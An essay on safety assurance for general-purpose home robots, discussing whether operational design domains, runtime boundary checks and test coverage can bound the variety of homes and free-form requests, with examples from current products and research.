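# Can homes be bounded for the safety assurance of general-purpose robots?

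## What a stated domain does in a safety argument

A general-purpose home robot is controlled by a learned model, takes requests in ordinary language, and attempts many household tasks. Several companies now take orders for these robots or test them in real homes. When a new machine could hurt people, safety engineers normally argue, with evidence, that it is safe enough under stated conditions. For example, a lift is safe up to a certain load, and a factory arm is safe as long as nobody climbs the fence around it. This approach works for a home robot only if someone can state the conditions, check them, and gather evidence that covers them.

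After dinner, someone tells a robot to clear the kitchen table. On the table are four plates, a half-full wine glass, a bread knife, a strip of blood-pressure tablets and a pan that came off the stove ten minutes ago. A two-year-old is sitting on the floor between the table and the dishwasher. A careful engineer would say the robot is safe to use if certain conditions hold. The cameras must be able to pick out clear glass under this lamp, the pan must be light enough for the arm to hold steady, the floor must be dry, and the robot must stop when a child comes within reach. The tablets must also not end up in a drawer that the child can open, a condition that depends on what tablets are rather than on lighting or weight.

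### The safety case and the design domain

Engineers call the whole argument a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. That is close to the common definition, which Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues adopt in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2026), a method from the University of York. A robot therefore can't have a safety case independent of its use and environment. A case for clearing tables in a test kitchen doesn't transfer to the same robot in a nursery.

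The name for these conditions, operational design domain, comes from automated driving. SAE J3016, the standard that sets the field's vocabulary, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry that reproduces the definition, these conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, or the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, which writes standards for the car industry, gives two contrasting examples. A low-speed shuttle's domain might be fixed routes through a town, including pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway chauffeur system's might be only four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions.

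The operational domain, unlike the operational design domain, is the set of conditions the system actually meets in use, whether or not anyone designed for them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticizes J3016 for never relating the two and defines the design domain as the subset of the operational domain in which engineers built the system to work safely. The table-clearing robot's operational domain includes the toddler even if the maker never considered toddlers.

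Shakeri's formal version shows why a stated domain is such an economical device. The world comes as a list of attributes, each with its own type of value. Road type can be motorway, regional or rural; "pedestrian present" is true or false; speed is a real number. A statement compares an attribute with a value, so a small specification might read:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
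- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is either true or false at any given time and place. Infinitely many situations can satisfy all three, but the specification is finite because its writers only have to name the attributes that matter, not list every situation.

Some conditions for the kitchen are easy to write, such as object mass below two kilograms, a dry floor and no child within a metre and a half. The tablets are harder to specify. "Dangerous to a toddler if swallowed" is a valid attribute, but no sensor measures it, so the robot's learned model would have to infer it from the look of a foil strip.

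Shakeri also points out that a design domain belongs to a particular system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. This matters more for a home robot than for most machines, because its maker can replace the learned model overnight without changing the body. In *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains*, Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research on automated driving, and found that changes to the domain need to be managed but that few methods exist for doing so.

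### Four steps, and what breaks without each

The reasoning that connects the domain to the safety of the machine is short. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, sets it out for cars, and it carries over to the robot almost word for word:

1. State the conditions for the robot's work.
2. Show that it is safe inside them.
3. Show that it detects when they no longer hold.
4. Show that it then reaches a safe state.

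The first step draws on limits in what the machine can sense, such as Hawkins's example of low, oblique sunlight blinding a car's cameras, and in what it can do, such as braking on ice. Engineers use the written conditions to decide which tests to run and which data to collect. They also use them to judge coverage, the degree to which tests, data or analysis represent the conditions inside the domain. Without stated conditions, a maker could film a thousand successful table clearings and nobody could say what range of conditions they were meant to represent.

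If a domain description leaves out a condition, engineers may never consider it, and it can turn up later as an unexpected hazard. Hawkins and colleagues describe a delivery robot in an office whose domain description mentions "walls" and "doors". Some sensors, including laser scanners, can't detect a translucent wall or door, so the description must also include the material. But as detail is added, the combinations of conditions multiply until no one can analyse them. Hawkins and colleagues offer no formula for the right level of detail and expect engineers to revisit it as they learn more. Existing descriptions for roads help in choosing that level, though Hawkins notes that none is claimed to be complete.

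The second step is ordinary safety engineering, which means finding the hazards, designing against them and testing. Without it, the boundary only describes where the robot will operate, and a robot that correctly recognizes an ordinary dry kitchen can still drop a knife there. Where the evidence falls short, Hawkins and colleagues would restrict the conditions further. Even good engineering leaves a gap, since in their account the domain includes scenarios nobody has identified. They want as few of these as possible, but accept that an exhaustive list is impossible for a complex, open setting such as a city street.

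The third step matters because conditions change while the robot is running. The York guidance describes a farm robot designed for rain but not for snow. As the temperature falls during heavy rain, the rain turns to sleet and then to snow, with no clear point at which the robot can detect that it has left its domain. Operating outside the operational design domain is called an excursion. Without a working third step, the robot carries on with no safety evidence to support what it does.

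Hawkins and colleagues state that a system won't be able to recognize the boundary perfectly, so designers approximate. They may have the system monitor a stand-in for the quantity they care about, as when a car uses the speed of its automatic wipers to judge whether rain is too heavy. Or they may set the limit early, as with a drone that can fly in winds up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit. Such margins protect against late detection but also cause false alarms, and users will soon switch off a robot that abandons the table whenever a shadow crosses it.

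The fourth step matters even for a machine that can stop, because stopping is not always safe. A car can hand control back to a driver or stop somewhere sensible, but a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan above a child is still dangerous, and cutting its power may be worse. A robot's fallback is what it does when it cannot safely continue its task, and the right fallback depends on what was happening just before. Handing control to a person is also a fallback, but it is slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to steady the steering of an automated car after taking over. They add that people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and that a remote operator has an even harder job.

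A little arithmetic shows how the steps fit together. Let *e* be the share of requests during which the robot is outside its domain, and let *r*(in) and *r*(out) be the chance of harm per request inside and outside it. The overall chance of harm per request is then

(1 − *e*) × *r*(in) + *e* × *r*(out).

Step two keeps *r*(in) low, while steps three and four keep *r*(out) low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot causes harm once in a million requests inside its domain and once in a thousand outside it, and that one request in a hundred falls outside. The total is about eleven harms per million requests, ten of them from outside the domain, so more testing inside the domain would barely reduce the total.

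The sum also shows a problem with the advice to restrict the conditions when evidence runs short. Restricting a domain on paper moves some requests from the first term to the second without changing anything in the kitchen. It helps only if the robot recognizes and declines those requests, or if people stop making them.

### From cars to other autonomous machines

The four steps don't mention roads, so York's SACE method can apply them to autonomous systems in general. Its introduction names domestic environments among the places where the behaviour of these systems may cause harm. The top claim in a SACE safety case is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument for it has one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it, the same division as in the arithmetic above. Hawkins and colleagues leave others to define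 "sufficiently safe" because, they say, it involves ethics, law and public attitudes to risk as well as engineering.

SACE uses an operational domain model instead of J3016's operational design domain. The model defines the scope within which engineers can demonstrate that the system is acceptably safe when it operates autonomously. This is stricter than J3016, which lets a driving feature have a design domain because its makers intended it to work there. A home robot's maker could truthfully describe the product as designed for all homes and still have no operational domain model that covers them all.

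SACE also separates where a robot works from what it does. It divides the operating context into the autonomous capabilities, the domain model and the operating scenarios, which are the sequences of events that can occur in that domain. The office robot's capability is to carry small packages from place to place. A person loads and unloads them, so the safety case needs no evidence about the robot's grip on a parcel.

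Engineers can describe the task of a car or a parcel robot in one line, and it stays the same all day. The hard part is describing the surroundings, which is why most of the literature on domains concerns weather, road layouts and other road users. A robot that takes free-form requests gets a new task with each one, so its engineers must leave the task for the occupant to set.

Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* similarly extends the J3016 definition to any AI system, and describes a trade-off between how open the surroundings are and how much a machine can do without supervision. Driverless metro trains and caged factory robots are at one end, highly automated but confined to tightly restricted settings. Very slow surveillance robots in public spaces are near the other end. A robot that handled knives, hot pans and medicines unsupervised in an unfamiliar kitchen would combine open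 surroundings with a high level of automation.

### The robots now headed for homes

Such robots now exist, though few yet do what the general description promises. 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, when it still needed human help (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). According to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), buyers reserved 10,000 in five days, and in April 2026 the company was giving priority to tests in its own employees' homes and promising to begin customer deliveries that year. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that NEO's new hands still lacked the reliable autonomy that everyday chores require. Weave's Isaac 1, which has wheels and claws, costs $7,999, and deliveries were expected to start in September 2026, in California only (TechRadar, *Maybe robots don't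 need legs or fingers to do laundry*). The Nori A3 costs under $1,700, with a batch of 100 planned for the autumn (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). Figure had its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 rented homes they had never entered before. They completed 56% of whole-task trials, against 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The Chinese company Xpeng expects its Iron humanoid to reach homes in one to two years (Poultney, 2026, *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut*).

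These products differ a good deal in how much of a domain their makers have stated. Weave sells Isaac 1 for specific chores. The Next Web's *Weave's $7,999 Isaac 1 bets home robots don't need legs or fingers* reported that it picks up dirty clothes, folds clean ones, makes the bed and puts away shoes and toys, but doesn't load or run the washing machine, and that a human operator can take over remotely when a task gets tricky. An engineer could begin a safety case from that description. 1X (2026) advertised a software update for NEO in nearly opposite terms, as a way to "turn any request into an AI capability on demand", even with objects and surroundings the robot had never encountered.

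In driving, that ambition corresponds to level 5, the top grade of automation, which has an unlimited domain under the international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. If a robot's domain likewise includes every home and every request, the robot has no boundary to detect and no excursion to recover from, so the four steps reduce to providing evidence that it is safe everywhere. A maker who can't produce that evidence has to exclude some homes or requests, and has to describe the exclusions in terms that the robot's sensors and model can recognise in a home.

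Robot makers themselves stress that homes are hard to specify. *π0.5* (2025), the research company Physical Intelligence's account of a model for robots in unfamiliar homes, starts from the observation that "every home is different", and Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* points out that a living room changes constantly. Engineers developed the four-step argument for machines that did one job in places described beforehand. Does it still hold for a robot that may work in any home and do whatever the occupant asks?

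## What "bounded" can mean

Whether homes can be bounded depends on what counts as a boundary. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock began selling the Saros Z70, a robot vacuum cleaner with a small folding arm. According to Roborock (2025), the arm picks up socks, small towels, tissues and sandals that weigh under 300 grams. Its buyers' homes are as varied as anyone else's, and no engineer has described them, but the set of things the arm will pick up has a fairly sharp boundary.

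### Five kinds of boundary

Let *W* be the set of all situations a robot could meet. A situation includes the home, the people and objects in it, the request, and what happened earlier. A domain *D* is a subset of *W* (*D* ⊆ *W*), and there are several ways to define it.

A list boundary names everything that the domain allows. If *L* is the list, *D* contains the situations in which everything the robot handles is on *L*. The Saros Z70 has such a list, which included sandals but not shoes in general when TechRadar's *Roborock Saros Z70 review* appeared. Any object on the floor that is not on the list is outside the domain, even if it is harmless.

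A range boundary sets limits on quantities that someone can measure:

*D* = {*w* ∈ *W* : *a*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ(*w*) ≤ *b*ᵢ for every *i*}

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the limits of each quantity *x*ᵢ. For a home robot, the limits might be light between 100 and 2,000 lux, a floor slope of at most 3 degrees and objects of at most 2 kilograms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from aviation, a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Six ranges limit the aircraft's position and tilt, including a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way.

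With a sampled boundary, the domain is the population from which the maker drew its test homes, and nobody describes the homes themselves. Suppose a housing association owns 6,000 two-bedroom flats, and a maker picks 40 of them at random and tests its robot there. The domain is then everything that happens in the 6,000 flats. Salvador reported that Figure ran trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. Those homes could define a domain in the same way, but only if Figure named the population they came from.

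A single-home boundary covers one particular home, which someone surveys before the robot is used and checks again as the home changes. *D* contains the situations that arise in that home and differ from the survey by no more than an agreed amount. The Saros Z70 does a limited survey of this kind when it first drives through the rooms and draws a map, which doesn't record what is under the sink. TechRadar's reviewer corrected the map by splitting the living space into a kitchen and a living room.

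An action boundary limits what the robot may do, or how much harm it can cause, whatever the home is like. If *A* is everything the robot's body could do and *P* ⊆ *A* is what it may do, the domain is *W* × *P*, which pairs every situation with only the permitted actions. For example, 1X's NEO has a soft body and moves slowly (Merritt, 2026), and this is true in any home. The permitted actions can also depend on sensor readings. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a robot within 2 metres of the edge of its 16-metre outdoor workspace may not move further out.

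Real products mix these kinds of bound, and it isn't always obvious which one is limiting the robot. BGR's *Roborock Saros Z70 Review* gives the arm's rated load as 300 grams but says it can actually bear about 700. Between those two weights, only the robot's own sensing keeps it within the stated limit. Above about 700 grams, the arm is too weak to lift the object.

### Three tests

A robot can have a boundary that nobody knows. Any piece of software has a design domain whether or not anyone has defined it, according to *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023). Dario and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs on which a learned model is correct, and they call it purely theoretical, because finding it would take the right answer for every possible input. No safety case can rest on a boundary like that. To support one, a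 domain has to pass three tests:

- **Statement.** There is a finite specification *S* such that *D* = {*w* ∈ *W* : *S*(*w*) is true}.
- **Check.** There is a check *m* that takes what the sensors register in a situation, *o*(*w*), and returns "in" or "out". It is seldom wrong, and it answers early enough for the robot to act.
- **Coverage.** There is a finite set of tested conditions *T* ⊂ *D*, and a reason to expect that the harm rate in *D* is at most the rate found in *T* plus a known margin.

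The statement test rules out vague words. ASAM asks that a domain language classify every situation, even a fuzzy one, as "in" or "out". One of its examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm an hour with drops over 1 mm across. Engineers can also put many limits into a single formula. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for automated laboratories, combines limits on temperature, pressure and movement into a function *h*, and the edge of the safe region is wherever *h*(*x*) = 0.

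The check test has a hard limit, because no check can be right about both a situation inside *D* and one outside it if the sensors register exactly the same thing in both. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) describes such a case. A robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted halfway through rinsing it. Later someone asks the robot to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not paint remains. "Use only clean cloths" is easy to state, but the robot can't check it by looking. It has to wash the cloth again or take one that it knows to be clean.

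Checks can also wrongly reject a safe object or wrongly accept a forbidden one. In a dim room, TechRadar's reviewer saw the Saros Z70 misidentify two sandals and a sock as "Carry out bags" and leave them where they were. That error only left the owner some tidying to do, but mistaking a forbidden object for a sock would be dangerous.

For coverage, engineers usually have one of two reasons to trust a finite set of tests. One is closeness, meaning that every situation in *D* is near a tested one and small changes in the situation make only small changes in what the robot does. The other is random selection, which lets a tested sample represent a population within statistical limits that engineers can calculate. Closeness is a weaker reason for learned models than for motors and brakes because, as Dario and colleagues point out, a model can fail even on inputs that resemble its training data.

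Their runway system shows how a clearly written domain can still fall short. One of the specification's four conditions is clear daylight without bad weather, but the automatic check covered only the aircraft's position and tilt because the images came with no weather data. When the team added artificial fog to test images, the position data stayed the same, so the check could not detect the fog. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images lay within the six ranges, and the team dropped the rest.

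### Infinite, incomplete and irrelevant boundaries

An infinite set can have a good boundary, so people are wrong to infer that homes have none just because they vary without end. There are infinitely many temperatures from 5 to 40 °C, but the range can be stated with two numbers and checked with a cheap thermometer. Eight tests, at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 40 °C, leave no temperature in the range more than 2.5 degrees from a tested one. That is enough if the robot's behaviour changes gradually with temperature, but it could miss a seal that sticks only at 23 °C. "Every temperature above 5 °C" is as easy to state and check, but a finite number of tests can't cover it in this way because it has no upper end. A finite set can still be impossible to list in practice, as with the contents of every kitchen drawer in Leeds.

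An incomplete description can still be useful. Because no list of attributes can be exhaustive, ASAM measures completeness against a chosen reference. Someone must then decide how to treat whatever the specification doesn't mention. Shakeri describes a permissive assumption, under which every value of an unmentioned attribute is acceptable. As the overall setting, ASAM recommends a restrictive assumption, under which anything not mentioned is excluded. For example, if a specification doesn't mention pets, a cat in the doorway is inside the domain under the permissive assumption, but under the restrictive one the robot has left its domain and should stop.

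An incomplete description can also work as a one-way check. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring neural networks in use, notes that engineers generally have only a description that is too wide. Call the set it describes *D*′, so that *D* ⊆ *D*′. A robot outside *D*′ is also outside *D*, but a robot inside *D*′ may or may not be inside *D*. For example, "The floor is dry and no child is within a metre and a half" leaves out many other dangers, but the robot should stop when either half is false. A description that is true of everything would never stop the robot.

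How much an omitted situation matters depends on how often it arises. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes leaving out the rarest situations once the chance that they pose an unreasonable risk is low enough. If the omitted situations arise in one request in ten million, they would add only 0.1 harms per million requests even if every one ended in harm. But it is hard to know that the rate is really that low.

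The third mistake, probably the most dangerous, is to choose a boundary that is exact and easy to check but has nothing to do with the harm. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm follows a rule to stay clear of the pitcher, but the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table. An engineer could have tested clearances of 5, 10 and 15 centimetres and reported full coverage without varying the cord. Tsai and colleagues propose a better test, which keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed and changes only whether moving the lamp can pull the pitcher.

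Weight limits can mislead in a similar way, because an empty container and a full one may both be under the limit but need different handling. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a robot arm carrying water. When its controller ignored the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. They also report 30 trials of a four-legged robot that worked out its own rules from camera images. Its remaining failures came from misreading the situation or putting the boundary in the wrong place, never from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

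### Some hard cases

"No object over 2 kg" is a range boundary that is easy to state but harder to check. A camera can't weigh a lidded pan, so the robot has to lift it to find out, and if the pan is too heavy, the robot is already slightly outside its domain. A slow trial lift of a centimetre would make that tolerable. Tests with objects of several weights and shapes can then cover dropping and tipping. But a bread knife, a bottle of bleach and a strip of tablets all weigh well under 2 kg, so a weight limit alone would leave most of the danger in a kitchen inside the domain.

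The condition "no fragile objects" is too vague as worded, because people will disagree about whether a phone or a ripe peach is fragile. An engineer can make it exact by excluding anything that breaks when it falls 50 centimetres onto tile, but then the only sure way to check an object is to drop it. A more promising approach is to show photographs to a panel of people and define "fragile" as whatever most of them call fragile. The robot's model can then predict the panel's vote, and the maker can measure how often the prediction is wrong. A vague word can therefore be used in a bound if someone fixes its meaning by sampling people's judgements.

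The boundary "homes like those we tested" is hard to apply because "like" is vague. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) asks what it could mean for something to be unlike the training data when parts of a robot's model were trained on data from across the internet. Dario and colleagues check for unfamiliar runway images by measuring brightness, saturation and two other simple properties and rejecting extreme values. The same check could make a home robot reject an unusually dark kitchen, but it would accept a normally lit one with an oxygen cylinder in it. Membership is easier to check if the domain is a named population, such as the housing association's 6,000 flats, because the maker can compare the delivery address with the association's records.

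Read literally, the domain "this flat as surveyed on Monday" contains a single situation, and putting down a mug is enough to leave it. The definition needs a tolerance, such as "furniture within a metre of its mapped place and no new appliances". A robot can see that a chair has moved but not that somebody has swapped the contents of two cupboards. Evidence is easier to get for this domain than for any other, since the maker can test in the flat itself. But the survey doesn't limit what the occupant asks for, so the robot may still get a request that nobody tested.

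A limit on the robot's actions, such as "the arm never moves faster than 25 cm a second", is a useful comparison. The robot checks this limit by measuring its own joints, without needing to understand the home.

| Boundary | Kind | Statement | Check | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No object over 2 kg | Range | Pass | Pass, once the arm takes the weight | Only for harm that depends on weight |
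| No fragile objects | None, as worded | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Homes like those we tested | Sampled | Fail until someone names the population | Pass by address, not by camera | Pass, if the maker chose the homes at random |
| This flat as surveyed on Monday | Single-home | Pass, with a tolerance | Visible changes only | Pass, for the tasks tested there |
| Arm never faster than 25 cm a second | Action | Pass | Pass | Only for harm that depends on speed |

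### What "cannot be bounded at all" would have to mean

The weak version of the sceptical claim is that no list boundary passes all three tests, and the strong version is that no boundary of any kind does.

Taken literally, both are false, because the domain of a robot that stays switched off passes everything, and the domain of an arm that only picks up socks comes close. A sensible sceptic must mean that no *useful* domain passes, where *D* is useful if it covers some large share *u* of what occupants actually ask for. Much of the disagreement is about *u*. A maker who promises to handle any request has set it close to 1, while Roborock's list would satisfy someone who set it very low.

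There are good reasons to accept the weak claim, but the usual argument for it needs care. Sinha and colleagues call it infeasible to enumerate the long tail of semantic constraints, meaning common-sense rules that depend on what things are, such as not handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. That difficulty rules out a permissive definition, which allows everything except the listed dangers. A boundary can instead list what the robot may handle, and that list can be short. But any useful version would include both blueberries and one-year-olds, and the harm comes from putting them together. The list would have to name permitted combinations, and their number grows quickly as items are added.

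Sinha and colleagues accept that no training will cover every situation, but they don't make the strong claim. They still expect a safety case for such robots, one that relies heavily on evaluation. Tsai and colleagues don't make the strong claim either. They say that handling every kind of change they catalogue would not guarantee safety in every home, but they propose protections that should work in unfamiliar homes.

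Getting from the weak claim to the strong one takes separate arguments against ranges, samples, surveys and action limits, and also against mixtures of them. It is easy to specify a surveyed flat, a weight limit and a slow arm together, which makes the domain the overlap of all three. The checks can be combined too, though this produces more false alarms. Coverage is harder to combine, because evidence gathered for a wide domain may be sparse in a narrow one, as Dario and colleagues found when they discarded more than a third of their images. But the boundaries in the table have different gaps, so one may cover what another misses. A sceptic defending the strong claim would have to show that every useful mixture leaves some gap, and a single mixture that works would refute it.

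## Whether the variety of homes and requests defeats any description

People who doubt that homes can be bounded usually point to their variety. No two kitchens are alike, and nobody knows what the next occupant will ask for. Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Homes, occupants, objects and requests vary in ways that nobody can list.
2. Whether a situation is dangerous depends on how things combine and relate, not on each thing by itself.
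3. Nobody can describe the dangerous combinations except by listing them.
4. So no description of homes covers what matters for safety.

The argument that homes and requests are too varied to describe assumes that a description must list them. People seldom state this assumption, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. An engineer who could describe dangerous kitchens with something as compact as a temperature range would not need a list.

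### Variety without a list

Even for cars, which have one job, the list of things that vary is long. Koopman and Fratrik, in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, set out the factors that had turned out to matter in their work on automated vehicles. They sorted these factors along four axes, which carry over to the home fairly easily:

| Axis | For a car | For a home robot |
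|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Slopes, glare, blue stop signs | Rugs, steam, a cluttered worktop |
| Objects and events | Funeral processions, falling cargo, people crossing mid-block | A dog, a half-full glass, a child running in |
| Maneuvers | Turning, changing lanes, parking | Lifting, pouring, wiping |
| Fault management | Insects on a sensor, bald tyres, an out-of-date map | Flour on a camera, a greasy gripper, a low battery |

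Koopman and Fratrik say their list is almost certainly incomplete, and that a vehicle could handle every item on it correctly and still not be safe.

A description for home robots needs a fifth axis for free-form requests. A passenger gives a car a destination, and the car chooses among a few dozen maneuvers, but an occupant can ask a robot for anything they can say in a sentence. Very different requests can also require nearly the same arm motion, such as pouring water into a plant pot and pouring it for someone who has trouble swallowing.

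Requests also leave most of their content unsaid. Sinha and colleagues give the example of "clean the kitchen", which includes an unspoken expectation that the robot won't mix bleach with ammonia. Poddey, Brade and colleagues, engineers at Bosch, had already described this gap for automated driving in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019). They distinguish the purpose people write down from the one they have in mind, and point out that one abstract instruction can mean different things in different settings, so a maker who tests "clean the kitchen" in forty kitchens may have tested forty different requests.

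Koopman and Fratrik warn against leaving odd cases off the list as too unlikely to matter, because in a large fleet, unlikely things keep happening to some vehicle. Suppose the 10,000 people who reserved 1X's NEO each made 20 requests a day, an invented figure. A situation that arises once in a million requests would then come up about every five days, and there may be a great many different situations that rare.

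The obvious objection is that most of this variety, such as the titles on a bookshelf, has nothing to do with harm. Poddey and colleagues make a similar point about cars: metal structures by the road can matter to a car that uses radar, but heat radiation may not matter to a car with no sensor that it could disturb. Engineers only need to list what can affect a particular machine as it does a particular job. This makes the list much shorter for Roborock's sock-collecting vacuum cleaner, whose engineers don't need to know whether there is bleach under the sink.

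The objection is much weaker when the job isn't fixed. Poddey and colleagues say that which parts of the surroundings matter depends on the purpose. Every new request changes the purpose. A power strip on a table makes no difference to a robot folding a towel there, but it matters a great deal to one carrying a drink. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had current AI models control a robot arm, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip on its way to the right place. Most of a home is irrelevant to any one request, but almost all of it is relevant to at least one of the requests an occupant might make.

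### Harm that needs several things at once

Koopman and Fratrik want engineers to take every combination of factors across the axes and either show that the vehicle can handle it or declare it outside the domain. They also warn that some combinations are dangerous even when engineers have dealt with each factor separately.

Suppose engineers testing a table-clearing robot choose thirty factors with four possible values each. The floor might be dry, damp, wet or greasy, for example, and a cup might be empty, half full, full, or full and hot. That makes 4³⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at one per second would take about 37 billion years.

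Software engineers handle numbers like these with combinatorial test design. They look for a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once, instead of testing every combination. Thirty factors with four values each form 435 pairs of factors, and each of those has 16 pairs of values, which makes 6,960 in all. A single test sets all thirty factors, so it covers 435 pairs of values. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. A few hundred tests can cover all 259,840 triples of values.

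This takes much of the sting out of the astronomical number, as long as each harm needs only two or three things to coincide. Many software faults are like that, and so are many household accidents, since a hot pan and a bare hand are enough for a burn. But the method gives no assurance about larger coincidences. With three factors of two values each, these four tests cover every pair:

| Floor | Cup | Child nearby |
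|---|---|---|
| Dry | Empty | No |
| Dry | Full of hot tea | Yes |
| Wet | Empty | Yes |
| Wet | Full of hot tea | No |

No test puts a wet floor, a cup of hot tea and a child together, which is the combination most likely to scald someone.

In an example from Tsai and colleagues, a desk lamp's cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher, and even more conditions must coincide to cause harm. The pitcher falls only if the robot moves the lamp, the cord passes through the handle, the slack runs out, and the pitcher is both near the edge and light enough to slide. Even if all five conditions were among the thirty factors, there would be 145,926,144 possible combinations of five values, and thirty tests could include at most 3% of them. Covering them all would take at least 1,024 tests. For harms that need ten conditions at once, the minimum is over a million tests.

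The cord would probably not be among the thirty factors. Someone listing what could matter on a desk will think of the lamp, the pitcher, the light and the height of the table before the route a cord takes. Testing the listed factors, however thoroughly, does not reveal a factor that nobody listed. Relations between objects are especially easy to leave out because there are so many. A kitchen with 300 objects has 44,850 pairs, and the objects in any pair might be tangled, stacked, leaning on each other or dripping on each other.

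Tsai and colleagues distinguish two ways a robot can fail with the lamp. Its model may miss the link between the cord and the pitcher, or it may represent the link but fail to predict what a pull will do. When the robot can't see whether the cord goes through the pitcher's handle, they would have it look from another angle or ask someone. More generally, they argue that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the scene, on the evidence available at that moment. A robot that recognizes a lamp and a pitcher and finds a clear path between them therefore has no evidence that the pitcher is safe.

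The lamp is a contextual hazard, a danger that arises from what things are, how they relate or what happened earlier, and not from the robot's motion alone. Sinha and colleagues make contextual hazards one of the three main branches of their catalogue of robot risks and place them on a spectrum from physical to semantic. At the physical end, engineers can define a set of unsafe states, such as every position in which the arm hits a person, and draw on decades of mathematics to keep the robot out of it. At the semantic end, the danger comes from the meaning of things, as when a robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy or leaves a blanket on a space heater. Semantic harms also tend to be delayed. The blanket may lie on the heater for an hour before it burns, so the robot's sensors can register nothing wrong when the robot leaves it there.

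Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define a set of states that captures both ends of the spectrum. They also claim, in a single sentence and without proof, that nobody can list the semantic constraints. The claim is plausible, and people in other fields reached similar conclusions long before household robots existed.

### Why the list never closes

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, ran into this problem when he tried to write down common sense as sentences of logic. He wanted a rule for when a person can use a rowboat to cross a river. There must be oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken, and they must fit each other. Adding more conditions like these soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and somebody can always think of another one. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

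His remedy was a form of reasoning called circumscription. Roughly, the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are the ones that follow from the known facts, so if nothing known is wrong with the boat, it can be used. This permissive assumption about unmentioned conditions is sensible for crossing a river, but in a safety case it would mean treating a kitchen as safe because nobody had mentioned a reason why it wasn't. The restrictive assumption avoids that mistake but would never allow the boat to be used, because there is always some condition that nobody has confirmed.

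In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that most everyday concepts have an "open texture", meaning that people can't settle in advance how to apply them in every situation that might arise. Nobody has decided, for example, whether a cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying would still be a cat. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, which people can fix with a sharper rule, as a panel's vote does for "fragile". Open texture remains even then, because people write the sharper rule with familiar things in mind. A maker might write a rule that sends cups to the dishwasher without anticipating that an occupant would buy a mug with a battery and a heating element in its base.

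Open texture alone doesn't distinguish homes from other settings, since words like "load" and "door" are open-textured too, yet engineers still build safe lifts. It matters in practice when new kinds of things keep appearing, as they do in homes because people keep buying them.

Poddey and colleagues bring the same idea into engineering under the name "open context". An open context has infinitely many features and interactions, so nobody can describe it completely in formal terms. It also keeps changing, so new features can appear after the product is on sale. They add that a test sample is representative only if it reflects everything relevant in the larger set, and engineers can't know that it does without first analysing the purpose, the surroundings and the machine together. They don't conclude that assurance is impossible, but they aim for a system without unreasonable risk rather than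 a "perfectly valid" one, meaning one free of all risk, and they continue validation after release.

That seems the right response to all three versions of the problem. McCarthy, Waismann, and Poddey and colleagues give good reasons to think that a description of homes will always be incomplete. But incomplete descriptions can still be useful, as "stop when the floor is wet" is. The sceptical conclusion also requires showing that the situations left out are too frequent or too harmful to tolerate, which no argument about logic or language can do.

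### Sorting dangers into classes

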